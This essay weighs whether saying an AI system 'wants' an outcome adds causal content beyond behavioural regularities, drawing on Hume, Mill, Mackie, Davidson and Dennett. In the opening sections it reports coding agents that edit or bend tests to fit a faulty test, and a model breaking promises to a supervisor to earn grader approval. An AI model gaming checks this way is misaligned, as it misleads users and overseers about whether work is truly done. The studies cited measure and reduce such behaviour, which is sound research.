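# Does saying that an AI system wills an outcome state a causal fact beyond the regularities of its behaviour?

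## What is claimed when a model is said to want an outcome

Engineers, journalists and users often explain what an AI system did by naming something it wanted, tried or intended. Philosophers call an act or state of willing an outcome a volition, and they have argued for centuries over whether people's volitions cause their actions. The same question now comes up about software. A statement that a system has a volition is called an attribution here. An attribution might add a causal fact to a description of what the system regularly does, or it might only restate that description in livelier words.

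Suppose a programmer gives a coding agent, which writes and runs code on its own, a small project in which one test fails. The test runs a piece of code and compares the result with an expected answer. The agent could repair the faulty code, but it changes the expected answer in the test file instead, and the test passes. The programmer repeats this 100 times from the same starting point, and the agent edits the test in 90 of the runs. A colleague says that the agent wants the test to pass.

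The numbers are made up and the agent is an extreme case, but its conduct has real counterparts. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file". *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested seven models on 20 small programming tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the written specification, so no correct solution could pass all five. Two Anthropic models never cheated in 240 attempts. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 of its attempts, and the other four models cheated in between 65% and 86% of theirs. Most of the cheating was bending the solution to fit the bad test. Only two models edited the test file itself, in 18 and 9 of their 120 runs. In the coding tasks of *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), most of the 14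 set-ups never took the shortcut and reported the job as done.

### What the agent is made of

A language model is a program that takes a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of one) that might come next. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick is partly random, so the same starting point can lead to an edit in 90 runs and something else in ten. A coding agent is a language model whose output another program carries out as commands, such as opening a file or running a test.

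*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, describes the two main phases of training such a model. Developers first adjust the model's weights, the stored numbers that hold what it has learned, until it predicts existing text well. Then people or other AI systems rate its answers, and the developers adjust the weights again to make highly rated kinds of answer more probable. For coding tasks, the score can come from an automatic grader that runs tests. The "reward" in this second phase is a number that steers the adjustment, not something given to the model to enjoy. Rewarding passed tests makes whatever led to passes more likely, but it doesn't follow that the model wants tests to pass.

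Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing a particular prompt. Unlike the weights, they change from prompt to prompt. Researchers can read activations and also overwrite them. In an example from Goldstein and Levinstein, a model given the prompt "I ate these" should rate "apples" as likelier than "apple". Suppose a researcher finds the activations that seem to represent the plural and edits them to the singular. If "apple" then becomes the likelier word, the researcher has evidence that the model was using those activations, not just that an observer could decode the plural from them.

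### Three things the colleague might mean

The colleague may mean only that the agent, faced with a failing test, does things that end with the test passing. That is a behavioural regularity, a pattern that links a system's inputs and circumstances to its outputs without mention of inner states. People speak of animals this way when they say that every animal's goal is to maximise its inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, the spread of its genes). But, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, we don't particularly expect animals to think about it. If "wants" is shorthand of this kind, the remark is true of the agent even if nothing inside it has anything to do with tests passing.

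Or the colleague may be offering a tool for predicting runs that nobody has made yet. Suppose the programmer locks the test file. "It wants the test to pass" suggests that the agent will look for another way to a pass, and a bare tally of 90 in 100 suggests nothing either way. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into a measurement, for beliefs though not for wants. They put 16 differently worded questions to each model about each of 500 cases, in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. From some of the answers they inferred a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the remaining answers. For a yes-or-no decision their formula was

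logit Pr(yes | *z*) = α + β · logit(*z*)

where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, and α and β are constants fitted for each question. For the most capable models the predictions put the cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time.

Smolin and Wilder note that the tight formula matters because if *z* could relate to the answers in any way at all, one number could encode arbitrary behaviour, and "the model has a belief" would fit any behaviour and so predict nothing. The same applies to claims about what a model wants.

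Some philosophers think that success of this kind is all there is to having a mind, a view Goldstein and Levinstein call interpretationism. They quote Robert Stalnaker's definition of desire, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A sceptic can accept all of Smolin and Wilder's predictions and still deny that the models believe anything, and Smolin and Wilder themselves set aside whether interpretationism is right. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers speaks of quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which lets people use the predictions without taking a side.

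The strongest claim the colleague might be making is that an inner state of the agent represents the test passing and produces the edits. On this reading, the remark could be false even if every prediction drawn from it came true, because something else might produce the edits. Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking operates on inner representations, required that these representations have causal powers of their own. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models do have inner states that represent things and affect their output. They find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models' dispositions to act are stable enough for the models to count as having desires.

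Asking an agent what it would do has so far been a poor way to settle whether it wants an outcome. When Ozer and Nti described work dilemmas to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and asked it to choose, it picked the shortcut in none of 200 cases. Given real tasks with a test that contradicted the specification, it cheated in 103 of 120. The reasoning that agents wrote before acting is more informative. In 454 of the 467 cheating runs, the agents noted the contradiction. The cheating is therefore unlikely to have been a mistake, but this does not establish which aim, if any, it served, and Ozer and Nti make no claim about inner experience.

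### Two senses of "beyond"

Suppose a researcher records the agent's activations in all 100 runs and finds a pattern, P, that appears just before the edit in the 90 runs and never appears in the other ten. Reporting P goes beyond the regularities of outward behaviour, because the log of prompts and edits does not include P, and two agents with identical logs could differ in whether they have it. But "edits follow P" is itself a regularity, between the agent's internal activations and its behaviour.

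A person may want to make the stronger claim that P *makes* the edit happen, through some connection beyond the fact that edits follow P here and in all similar cases. That claim goes beyond any regularity, including those that link inner states to behaviour. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume denied that the world contains such connections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) explains that, on theories in his tradition, no causal powers underlie the regularities. A follower of Hume can accept everything the researcher reports about P. He can probably also accept that the agent would have left the test alone without P, since he takes the laws that support such a statement to be very general regularities too.

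An attribution can therefore claim something beyond a model's behaviour without claiming that causation is anything beyond regularity. People arguing over whether a model "really" wants something can easily confuse the two claims. An engineer who asks whether P is present, and what the agent does when someone removes it, doesn't need to know whether Hume was right about causation. The answer to the engineer's question also wouldn't persuade a philosopher who thinks Hume's account of causation leaves something out.

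### A working test

Comparing the cases requires a standard that doesn't presuppose an answer to Hume. Saying that a model wants an outcome adds causal content if it implies a result, under a changed circumstance or a manipulation, that can't be determined from the behavioural record, here the log of the 100 runs. A changed circumstance is something outside the agent, such as a locked file or a different instruction, while a manipulation alters the agent's weights or activations.

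A rival hypothesis to "it wants the test to pass" is that training left the agent with a habit of editing the test file whenever a check fails. Both fit the 90 runs. If the programmer locks the test file, an agent that wants a pass should try something else, such as adding code that returns the expected answer for that one check, while an agent with only the habit should be stuck. Zhong and colleagues made test files read-only in one experiment. This was particularly effective at reducing cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests, but other ways of cheating persisted. That looks more like habit in Opus 4.1 and more like pursuit of a pass in models that cheat in several ways. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers also restored altered tests before scoring, so part of the drop may come from edits that no longer counted.

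Changing a model's instructions is another way to change its circumstances. After their main runs, Ozer and Nti added one sentence to the prompt, telling the agent that the specification takes priority over a contradicting test, that it should leave such a test failing and explain the conflict, and that this was an acceptable outcome. They kept the statement that the task counts as accepted when all tests pass. Cheating stopped in all 280 runs, across all seven models. Zhong and colleagues had earlier cut the cheating rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 92% to 1% on one set of tasks by tightening the wording. The claim that these models wanted passing tests above all else was therefore false. The results fit better with the claim that they wanted to do what the user asked and misjudged what that was. But the added sentence also explicitly forbade the cheating, so a model that wanted to pass the tests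 but gave more weight to a direct order would have stopped too.

This last move can weaken the test. If the colleague explains each new result by adding another want (it wanted the pass, but it wanted to obey more), the attribution never implied anything in advance and adds no causal content. A *z* that may relate to the answers in any way has the same defect. So the colleague has to say beforehand what the agent will do when the file is locked.

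A model that aims at the grader's approval and a model that aims at what its developers intended behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, so observation alone cannot tell them apart. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by changing the model. They took a copy of OpenAI's o3 saved late in a training run without safety training, and trained two versions of it further on invented documents. One version's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and the other's described a grader that rewards honesty. Each version then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The first broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. With a copy from earlier in the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%. So whether the late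 copy kept its promise depended heavily on what the documents had taught it about the grader, and nobody could have inferred this from its behaviour before the further training.

The result is good, but it doesn't show that the model wants an outcome. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure can't distinguish a model that treats approval as an end from one that uses approval to protect some other objective. They also describe the documents as changing the model's beliefs, which itself attributes a mental state to the model.

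One objection to the whole procedure is that every result under a changed circumstance is more behaviour, so a behavioural regularity long enough to cover locked files, reworded prompts and everything else would yield the same predictions without the word "want". I think the objection is right about changed circumstances. Those results can show that an attribution holds beyond the recorded behaviour, which is enough for an interpretationist, but not that anything inside the agent corresponds to it. Manipulations come closer to showing such an internal counterpart. Neither kind of result bears on whether there are causal ties beyond all regularities.

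### How the main accounts read the example

Philosophers disagree about what a cause is and what an agent is, and each account reads the colleague's remark differently.

- On the regularity account, on which a cause is whatever its effect regularly follows, the want causes the edits if edits regularly follow states of that kind, and since the classical version allows no exceptions, 90 runs in 100 call for a fuller description of the circumstances or a probabilistic version.
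- From the intentional stance, Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, the remark is a good one so far as it predicts the agent's next moves.
- On the counterfactual account, roughly, the want caused an edit if the agent would not have made that edit without it.
- On the interventionist account, the want causes the edits if someone who changed the want alone, by a suitable manipulation, would thereby change how often the agent edits the test.
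- A defender of the exclusion argument replies that the network's computation already suffices for every edit, so that a want distinct from the computation has no work left to do.
- A believer in agent causation, the view that an agent and not only a state or event in it can cause an action, asks whether the coding agent is the kind of thing that can do anything of its own accord.

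## A person moving an arm: is the human will more than a regular antecedent?

A woman wants to greet a friend, and her arm goes up. If wanting ever causes anything, it does here. The case also sets the standard for machines, because it would be unfair to require a coding agent's "want" to have a kind of causal power that a person's lacks.

Most people would say that the woman doesn't need to infer the connection from past cases, because she feels herself raising the arm. Hume took this seriously, because if anyone ever perceives a tie between a cause and its effect, it should be when she moves her own body.

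### What Hume looked for in the will

In *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion*, a chapter of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume starts from the principle that every idea is a copy of something we have sensed or felt. Any idea we have of causal power must therefore come from some experience. Watching billiard balls collide doesn't supply it, because we see one ball arrive and the other leave, but nothing that binds the two events together. Hume argues that if we could see the power, we could predict the second ball's motion without ever having watched a collision, which nobody can do.

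Hume applies the same test to the will. If we felt the power by which willing moves a limb, we would know what it can do, and how, before trying. But we do not know how a thought moves matter, and Hume thinks that moving mountains by a secret wish would be no more mysterious. We can move the tongue and fingers at will, but not the heart or liver, and we learn only from experience which parts we can move. The will also moves the arm only indirectly, by first setting in motion muscles, nerves and "animal spirits" (a fluid that physiologists of the time supposed to run through the nerves), and perhaps smaller things still. The woman at the party may never have heard of any of these, so it is hard to see how she could feel her power over them.

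Physiologists have since learned a great deal about those intermediate steps. This doesn't weaken Hume's argument much, because they learned it by experiment and not by attending to what willing feels like, and they found a longer series of events, each following the one before.

Hume's best-known example is a man whose arm has suddenly become paralysed. At first the man tries to move it, and he feels just as able to do so as a healthy person does. Hume argues that, since consciousness never deceives, the paralysed man can't be conscious of a power he lacks. The healthy man has the same feeling, so he isn't conscious of a power either.

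The premise about consciousness is the weak point. A hallucinated dagger may look exactly like a real one, but it doesn't follow that nobody ever sees a real dagger. A defender of felt power could similarly say that the healthy man perceives his power and the paralysed man only seems to. Wood (2014), in *Hume and the Metaphysics of Agency*, explains why Hume may have thought he could rely on the premise. Charles Mayne had argued in 1728 that self-consciousness cannot be deceived, and that a mind knows its power of choosing before it has ever used it. Mayne even granted that if someone could lose a power without noticing, this would show that he had never been conscious of it, and Hume's patient is such a person. (Wood isn't certain that Hume had read Mayne, though a 1731 edition of a book Hume probably knew quotes him.) Against an opponent who trusts consciousness less, the example shows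 only that feeling able to move a limb doesn't guarantee that one can, and that a person finds out by seeing what happens.

Hume also considers the feeling of effort, as when someone pushes against a heavy door, as a possible source of our idea of power. He objects that we ascribe power in many cases that involve no effort, such as calling up an idea, and to lifeless matter, which feels nothing. He adds that we learn only from experience what follows an effort. He concedes, however, that the feeling is part of the ordinary, imprecise notion of power.

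So no one can perceive a tie between the two events in any single case. The hundredth case is just like the first, except that by then the observer has formed a habit of expecting one event when the other occurs. Hume therefore defines a cause in two ways. In the first definition, a cause is an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. In the second, a cause is an object that is followed by another and whose appearance always makes us think of that other object.

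Hume restates his definition by similarity as "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed", and he presents the two as equivalent, but they differ. The definition concerns what always happens, while the restatement concerns what would have happened without the first object, which is the starting point of the counterfactual account. If one event always preceded another that would have happened anyway, it would be a cause by the definition but not by the restatement.

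### The case for a felt power

Some have thought that the will gives us more than succession. In *A System of Logic*, John Stuart Mill describes a theory, revived in his own time, that will is the only true cause. Its supporters held that we are conscious of exerting force in an act of will, whether or not any movement follows, and that we therefore know our power before we have any experience of its results. A volition would then be an efficient cause, meaning one that brings its effect about and doesn't merely come before it. Some supporters concluded that the earth moves round the sun because God wills it to.

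Rowland Hazard gave a more careful defence in *Causation and Freedom in Willing*, which includes two long letters to Mill. Hazard saw that the argument from muscles and nerves doesn't settle where the idea of power comes from. He pointed out that a person could get the idea of motion from watching the sun appear to go round the earth, although it doesn't. Likewise, a person could get the idea of causing from moving an arm while knowing nothing about what happens between the willing and the movement, or even being wrong about all of it.

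Hazard argues that we are born expecting effort to move our limbs. Mill held that we learn this from experience. Hazard replies that a baby must make an effort to move before it can have that experience, and that nobody makes an effort to do something without some expectation that effort is the way to do it. His evidence is that newborns carry out the complicated series of muscular movements needed to breastfeed as well at birth as after long practice.

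This argument has a gap, because a baby's early movements need not be efforts directed at anything. It could kick by reflex or at random, notice what follows, and only later kick on purpose. Even if Hazard is right that babies are born expecting movement to follow effort, having that expectation is different from perceiving a power. It would fit Hume's definition by expectation rather well, with instinct in place of habit. Hazard allows that only experience may tell us whether such expectations are well founded.

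Mill holds that a volition causes a movement only in the way that cold weather causes a pond to freeze or a spark makes gunpowder explode. We are conscious of the volition and of the movement that follows it, but we know the connection between them only from experience. He sees no reason to think that we would ever have discovered that volitions move things if our nerves had been paralysed all our lives.

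Mill attributes the appeal of the opposite view to familiarity. Moving follows willing immediately, and we have experienced this constantly since infancy, so it seems to need no explanation, while a magnet moving iron seems to need one. The Greek philosopher Thales was content to explain everything by water, and Anaximenes by air. The followers of Descartes found the action of mind on body the most inconceivable thing of all, and concluded that when a man wills to move his foot, God moves it for him. These thinkers all relied on what they could or couldn't conceive and reached incompatible conclusions, so conceivability is poor evidence for any of those conclusions.

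Hazard complained that if there is no causal force, a wise man who sees that he should move away from a fire is not caused to move by seeing this. But Mill doesn't deny that the man's perception and his wish to avoid being burnt cause him to move. He denies that causing, in minds or in gunpowder, is anything more than a certain kind of regular succession. So the dispute depends on whether Mill can specify which kind of regular succession counts as causing.

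### The regularity account in full

On the simplest version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it, an event *c* of type C causes an event *e* of type E if and only if

1. *c* is next to *e* in space and time, directly or through a chain of neighbouring events,
2. *c* comes before *e*, and
3. every event of type C is followed by an event of type E.

Wanting to wave fails the third condition, because people often want to wave but don't, since their hands are full or they lose their nerve. Mill responds by treating the whole set of conditions as the cause, including negative ones such as nothing holding the arm down. When all these conditions are met, the movement always follows.

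The philosopher Thomas Reid had objected that if causes are just invariable antecedents, night causes day. Mill answers that the succession must also be "unconditional", meaning that it would hold whatever we supposed about everything else. Day follows night only if the sun rises. If the sun stayed below the horizon, the night would go on for ever, and if it had always been above the horizon, there would have been day without any night before it. Mill insists that we learn this from experience too, because we have plenty of evidence about what the sun does that is independent of the alternation of day and night. Later writers in this tradition hold that the regularities that count as laws of nature are those that belong to the simplest and most informative system of truths about the world, and "day follows night" is at best a consequence of some of them.

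J. L. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, gave the account a more exact form. Experts find that a short-circuit caused a house fire. They don't mean that the short-circuit was necessary, since an overturned oil stove would have done as well, or that it was sufficient, since a sprinkler in the right place would have prevented the fire. They mean that it was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that was sufficient, though other sets would have been sufficient too. Mackie called this an inus condition, from the initials of "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient". In symbols, A is an inus condition of P if, for some X and Y,

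P occurs if and only if (A and X) or Y,

where neither A nor X is sufficient for P alone. In the fire, A is the short-circuit, X includes inflammable material and the lack of a sprinkler, and Y covers the oil stove and all the other ways of starting a fire. On Mackie's analysis, someone who says that A caused P often implies four things: that A is at least an inus condition of P, that A was present, that the factors in X were present, and that no rival set in Y was present as well.

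This analysis fits the arm much better. The woman's want is A. X includes her working nerves, a free hand and the absence of any stronger contrary want, while Y includes a muscle spasm or somebody else lifting her arm. The paralysed man has A but lacks part of X, so his case doesn't show that volitions do nothing, just as a short-circuit with nothing inflammable nearby doesn't show that short-circuits never cause fires.

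The coding agent fits the same pattern. If it had the want in every run, some part of X was missing in the ten runs without an edit, and X has to include the results of its random word choices.

### The barometer

Low air pressure causes both a barometer's fall and the storm that follows. The fall does not cause the storm, even though, with a good instrument, it comes first every time.

Mill can say that the succession isn't unconditional, since storms would come if nobody had ever built a barometer. Mackie's more exact version turns out to have more trouble. Suppose that these two regularities hold:

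- The barometer falls if and only if the pressure is low and the instrument works, or somebody has tampered with it.
- A storm comes if and only if the pressure is low and the air is moist, or some other storm-making conditions are present.

If the barometer has fallen and nobody has tampered with it, the pressure must be low, and if the air is also moist, a storm will follow. So the fall, the untouched barometer and the moist air are together sufficient for a storm. Without the fall, the other two are not sufficient, because there is no storm on most moist days with an untouched barometer. The fall is therefore at least an inus condition of the storm, and if Mackie's other conditions for causation are met, his analysis makes it a cause.

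Mackie knew of the problem. In his example, factory hooters in Manchester sound at five o'clock, just before workers in London go home. He thought his theory lacked a notion of causal priority, which he explained roughly by what an agent could have prevented. Silencing the Manchester hooters wouldn't keep anyone in London at work. He wasn't satisfied with his analysis of causal priority.

More recent regularity theorists, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys, try to do without that notion by removing every redundant sufficient set from the list. Whenever the barometer falls in moist air without being tampered with, the pressure is low and the air is moist. The set containing the barometer can therefore be removed, because it covers no storm that the set containing the pressure doesn't already cover. The set containing the pressure has to stay, because some storms arrive when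 the barometer is broken. On this view, a factor is a cause if it remains after these removals and still remains as more factors are taken into account.

This works only because barometers sometimes break and people sometimes tamper with them. If the needle always fell exactly when the pressure did, the two sets would cover the same storms, and the regularities would give no reason to discard one and keep the other.

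The woman's want might be like the barometer. Some earlier process in her brain might produce both the want and, by a separate route, the raised arm. The want would still reliably come before the movement, and she would still feel that it caused the movement. Leibniz held a view with this structure. As Mill recounts, he thought that our volitions are no more connected with our muscles than two clocks wound up to strike at the same instant are with each other. On Leibniz's view, God set both going.

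Introspection can't exclude the possibility that one brain process causes both the woman's want and her arm movement, since she would feel the same either way. Observing more ordinary arm movements can't exclude it either if the want and the process always occur together. Only cases where the process occurs without the want, or the want arises in some other way, would help. The same problem arises for the pattern P that preceded the coding agent's edits. Perhaps the network's response to the failing test produces P on one path and the edit on another. The notes that Ozer and Nti's agents wrote before cheating may likewise not have caused it, just as a falling barometer doesn't cause the storm that follows.

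### Ryle's regress

Everyone discussed so far assumed that volitions exist and asked what they do. Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, thought this assumption was mistaken. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he attacked what he called the myth of volitions, the theory that a movement is voluntary because an inner act of willing caused it.

Suppose that a man pulls a trigger voluntarily, and that his act is voluntary because he willed it. Was the willing itself voluntary? If he couldn't help willing it, it is odd to say that willing it made the pull voluntary. If the willing was voluntary, then on this theory an earlier act of willing must have caused it, and the same question arises about that one, without end. Ryle also remarked that nobody outside philosophy reports having performed a certain number of volitions before lunch.

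Ryle offered a different account of what "voluntary" means. When a boy ties a granny knot and we want to know whether it was his fault, we ask whether he knew how to tie a reef knot, whether anyone forced him, and whether something like numb fingers prevented him. We don't look for an event in his mind just before he tied it. Ryle treated motives similarly. Saying that a man boasted from vanity is more like saying that a window broke because glass is brittle than saying that it broke because a stone hit it. It relates the boast to how he tends to behave.

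The regress refutes the theory Ryle describes, on which being caused by a willing is what makes anything voluntary. It is much less of a problem for Mill, who needs only a state that comes before the movement and helps to bring it about. Wanting to greet her friend isn't something the woman does or decides to do, so there is no need to ask whether she did it voluntarily. People who explain an AI system's behaviour by what it wants can give the same answer, as long as they don't posit a separate act of will inside the network that turns a computation into a choice.

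### Wanting, acting and acting for a reason

Some philosophers after Ryle, including A. I. Melden, argued that a want couldn't be a cause even if it were a real state. Hume held that cause and effect are distinct, so we can always conceive of one without the other. But we can only say which want the woman has by mentioning what she wants to do, which is to greet her friend. And if she had the opportunity, knew how, had no reason against it and still did nothing, we would doubt that she had wanted to. The connection between wanting and acting therefore seems to come from the meaning of the words, which would make it logical rather than causal. Stalnaker's definition of desire raises the same worry, since on it "she acted because she wanted to" may amount to "she acted because she was disposed to act".

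The paralysed man wants to move his arm, and we can say exactly what he wants, but the arm stays where it is. Describing a want by the movement it aims at doesn't guarantee that the movement happens. Wood notes that critics in Ryle's tradition, and others influenced by Elizabeth Anscombe, deny that willing and acting are separate events, and R. F. Stalley calls Hume's patient "clearly fictitious". Wood replies that Hume was drawing on a long line of such cases. In Arnold Geulincx's *Ethics* (1675), a man's arm becomes paralysed in his sleep, and in the morning he tries to pick up his shirt as usual, but his hand lies limp on the bed. Jean Fernel, a sixteenth-century physician, had also written that no act of will, however strong, can move a limb whose nerves have failed.

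Donald Davidson gave the more general answer in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Whether one event caused another doesn't depend on how anyone describes them, whereas logical connections hold only between descriptions. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by its wording, but a short circuit still started the fire. In the same way, a description of the woman's want that mentions greeting can pick out a state that caused her arm to rise.

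Davidson's positive argument has had more influence. A person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. Suppose the woman wants both to greet her friend and to attract the waiter. Either want would make sense of a raised arm, but she raises it to greet her friend. Since the other want fits the action just as well, fitting the action can't be what makes a want the reason she acted. Davidson proposed that the reason she acted on is the one that caused her to act, and he challenged anyone who disagreed to say what else "because" could mean.

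A follower of Ryle might answer that the difference lies in what she tends to do. If the friend had left the room, her arm would have stayed down, and if the waiter had left, it would still have gone up. We would probably tell the difference that way. But we can still ask what made those statements true of her at that moment, and the obvious candidate is which of her states was producing the movement.

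A regularity theorist can agree with most of this. In Mackie's terms, the want for the waiter was present but part of its X was missing, perhaps because she had decided to order later. But he can't insist that wants of her sort are always followed by raised arms, and Davidson didn't think they are. Davidson held that when one event causes another, some law covers the pair, but the law might be a physical one that contains no word for wanting. His view also helps with one-off causes, which are awkward for any regularity theory. A meteor presumably killed off the dinosaurs, though no regularity links meteors to the extinction of dinosaurs, which could happen only once.

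Davidson later showed that causation alone is not enough for acting on a reason. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He realises that he could let go, and this thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His want caused the result he wanted, but he didn't drop the man on purpose. The want has to cause the act in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out what that way is.

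### What a regularity theorist can say of the coding agent

A regularity theorist can say that an AI agent's want caused it to edit a test in the same sense that a woman's want caused her to raise her arm. Someone may object that the agent is only a mechanism in which one state regularly follows another. On the regularity theorist's view, the same is true of the woman, so the objector has to point to something more in her case. Her feeling of power over her arm doesn't supply it, if Hume's arguments are sound.

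To say it truthfully, though, he needs more than the log of prompts and edits. There must be a state that he can identify independently of the edits it explains, and circumstances that, together with that state, are always followed by an edit. The state must also remain after the pruning that removes barometers. As with Davidson's waiter, an agent could have a state that fits the edit perfectly, such as one that represents the test passing, and still edit the file because of something else.

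If that state and some other feature of the computation appear together in every run, the regularity theorist cannot choose between them without runs in which only one appears. Such runs seldom occur on their own, but a researcher who can change a network's activations can produce them. The agent's own report would not settle the question either. An agent whose test file is locked might say that it is about to fix the test as confidently as one whose file is open, much as the paralysed man feels able to lift his arm.

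He should also be wary of how satisfying "it wanted the test to pass" sounds. Mill thought people naturally explain whatever they don't understand by likening it to their own deliberate acts, and he quotes Reid's observation that languages are full of this habit, as in "the sun rises" and "the winds blow". Mill's own rule was stricter. He ascribed life and feeling to other people and to animals because their behaviour conformed to the same laws as his own, but not to fire or mountains, whose behaviour didn't. A coding agent falls somewhere between the animals and the fire. It may try another route when one is blocked, as a person who wants something would, but one added sentence can also change its behaviour completely. People have to find out case by case how much of the human pattern it shares.

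## A thermostat and a chess program: wanting as a way of predicting

A regularity theorist who says that a want caused an edit must first find some state inside the agent to call the want. People usually attribute wants without doing this. A chess player facing a computer thinks "it wants my bishop" and moves the bishop, usually wisely, although he knows nothing about the circuits. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked what such a player is doing. On the account he developed over the next twenty years, a person can truly say that a machine wants something without first finding a state inside it that is the want.

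### Three ways to predict a machine

Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting the chess computer, which he called stances.

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. They would trace the effects of a keystroke through every circuit until the computer printed its reply. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. In practice people take this stance towards computers when something has gone wrong, as when they predict that a flooded computer won't play chess, whatever its program.

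Someone who takes the design stance ignores what a machine is made of and assumes it will work as designed. Anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at the dial, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. A patient opponent with a copy of the chess program could work out the computer's reply by following the instructions himself, and he would be wrong only if the computer broke down.

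The player who moves his bishop takes the intentional stance. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) explains that someone taking this stance treats a thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to satisfy those desires. The player assumes that the computer knows the rules and the position, aims at checkmate, and will choose a strong move. He often can't tell which one, but perhaps only half a dozen of the many legal moves are reasonable. His prediction fails if the program has a weakness and plays a bad move, which nobody could foresee from this stance.

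The same recipe works on a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room has reached the temperature it "wants". But here the recipe saves almost no effort, because a thermostat's design is just as easy to understand.

In 1971 Dennett cautioned that his definition didn't imply that such systems really have beliefs and desires. One could call them "belief-analogues" and make the same predictions. Ten years later he claimed that being a true believer is just being a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively. On the later view, the colleague who says that the coding agent wants the test to pass is right if that desire is part of the interpretation that best predicts the agent across many situations.

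### Why the stance is more than a fiction

If every prediction of this kind counted, everything would have wants. Dennett's example is the lectern in the room where he was speaking. We could predict that it will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. The prediction comes true, but everyone already knew that the lectern wouldn't move, and Dennett chose the belief and the desire to fit. A colleague who explains every new result by giving the coding agent another want is also choosing wants to fit what is already known, but means them as a serious explanation.

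The thermostat is a less silly case. It would control the water level in a tank equally well if connected to different equipment, so it is hard to say that it has beliefs about heat or rooms. Dennett imagines gradually giving it an eye that recognises shivering people, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs its mechanism could do and makes it more reasonable to say that its beliefs are about the room it heats, but Dennett finds no point at which real belief begins.

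*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a more demanding criterion, which it calls the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many different ways, prompted by different sights and smells, and no chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. Saying that the animal wants food groups these behaviours together. A simple thermostat does badly by this criterion because a metal strip that bends as the room warms explains every occasion on which the thermostat opens the switch. The criterion favours saying that the coding agent wants a pass if it reaches one by several routes that have little else in common.

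Robert Nozick objected to Dennett that people might talk of wants only because they aren't clever enough to do without them. He imagined Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict every human movement from the motions of particles. To them, a person is as simple as a thermostat is to an engineer. Dennett replies with the example of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords, but if that is all they see, they miss that countless other movements, by him or somebody else, would have affected the market in the same way.

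Dennett also imagines a contest. A Martian and a human both hear Mrs Gardner say on the telephone that her husband should pick up some wine, since he is bringing the boss to dinner within the hour. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same after calculating every bend and near-collision on the road, and can't understand how the human managed it with so little information. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether its predictions come true doesn't depend on them. Astrologers also find patterns in human affairs, but Dennett (1991) points out in *Real Patterns* that nobody has got rich by betting on those.

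### A pattern in a thousand choices

*Real Patterns* also proposes a test for whether a pattern is real. Dennett prints six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. One program drew them all as five black bars on a white ground, then added varying amounts of random error. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If there are few errors, it takes fewer bits to describe the bars and list the dots that are wrong. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. In the picture with the most errors, the list of wrong dots is so long that describing the bars saves nothing, so Dennett says the bars aren't there, even though the program started by drawing them.

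The same calculation works for goals. Suppose that a log records 1,000 moments at which the coding agent could take either of two steps, and that without a hypothesis about its aims both steps seem equally likely each time. Listing its choices takes 1,000 bits. Somebody then proposes that it always takes the step more likely to make the test pass, and this is right 950 times. A reader who has been given this hypothesis only needs to know where it fails. Naming the 50 failures one at a time costs about 10 bits each, or 500 in total, but a better code can exploit the fact that failures are rare. If a hypothesis is right with probability *p*, the smallest average cost per choice is

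H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.95 this is about 0.286 bits per choice, so 1,000 choices take about 286 bits. The message must also include the goal. At 8 bits a character, "make the test pass" takes 144 bits, which brings the total to about 430, or 570 fewer than 1,000.

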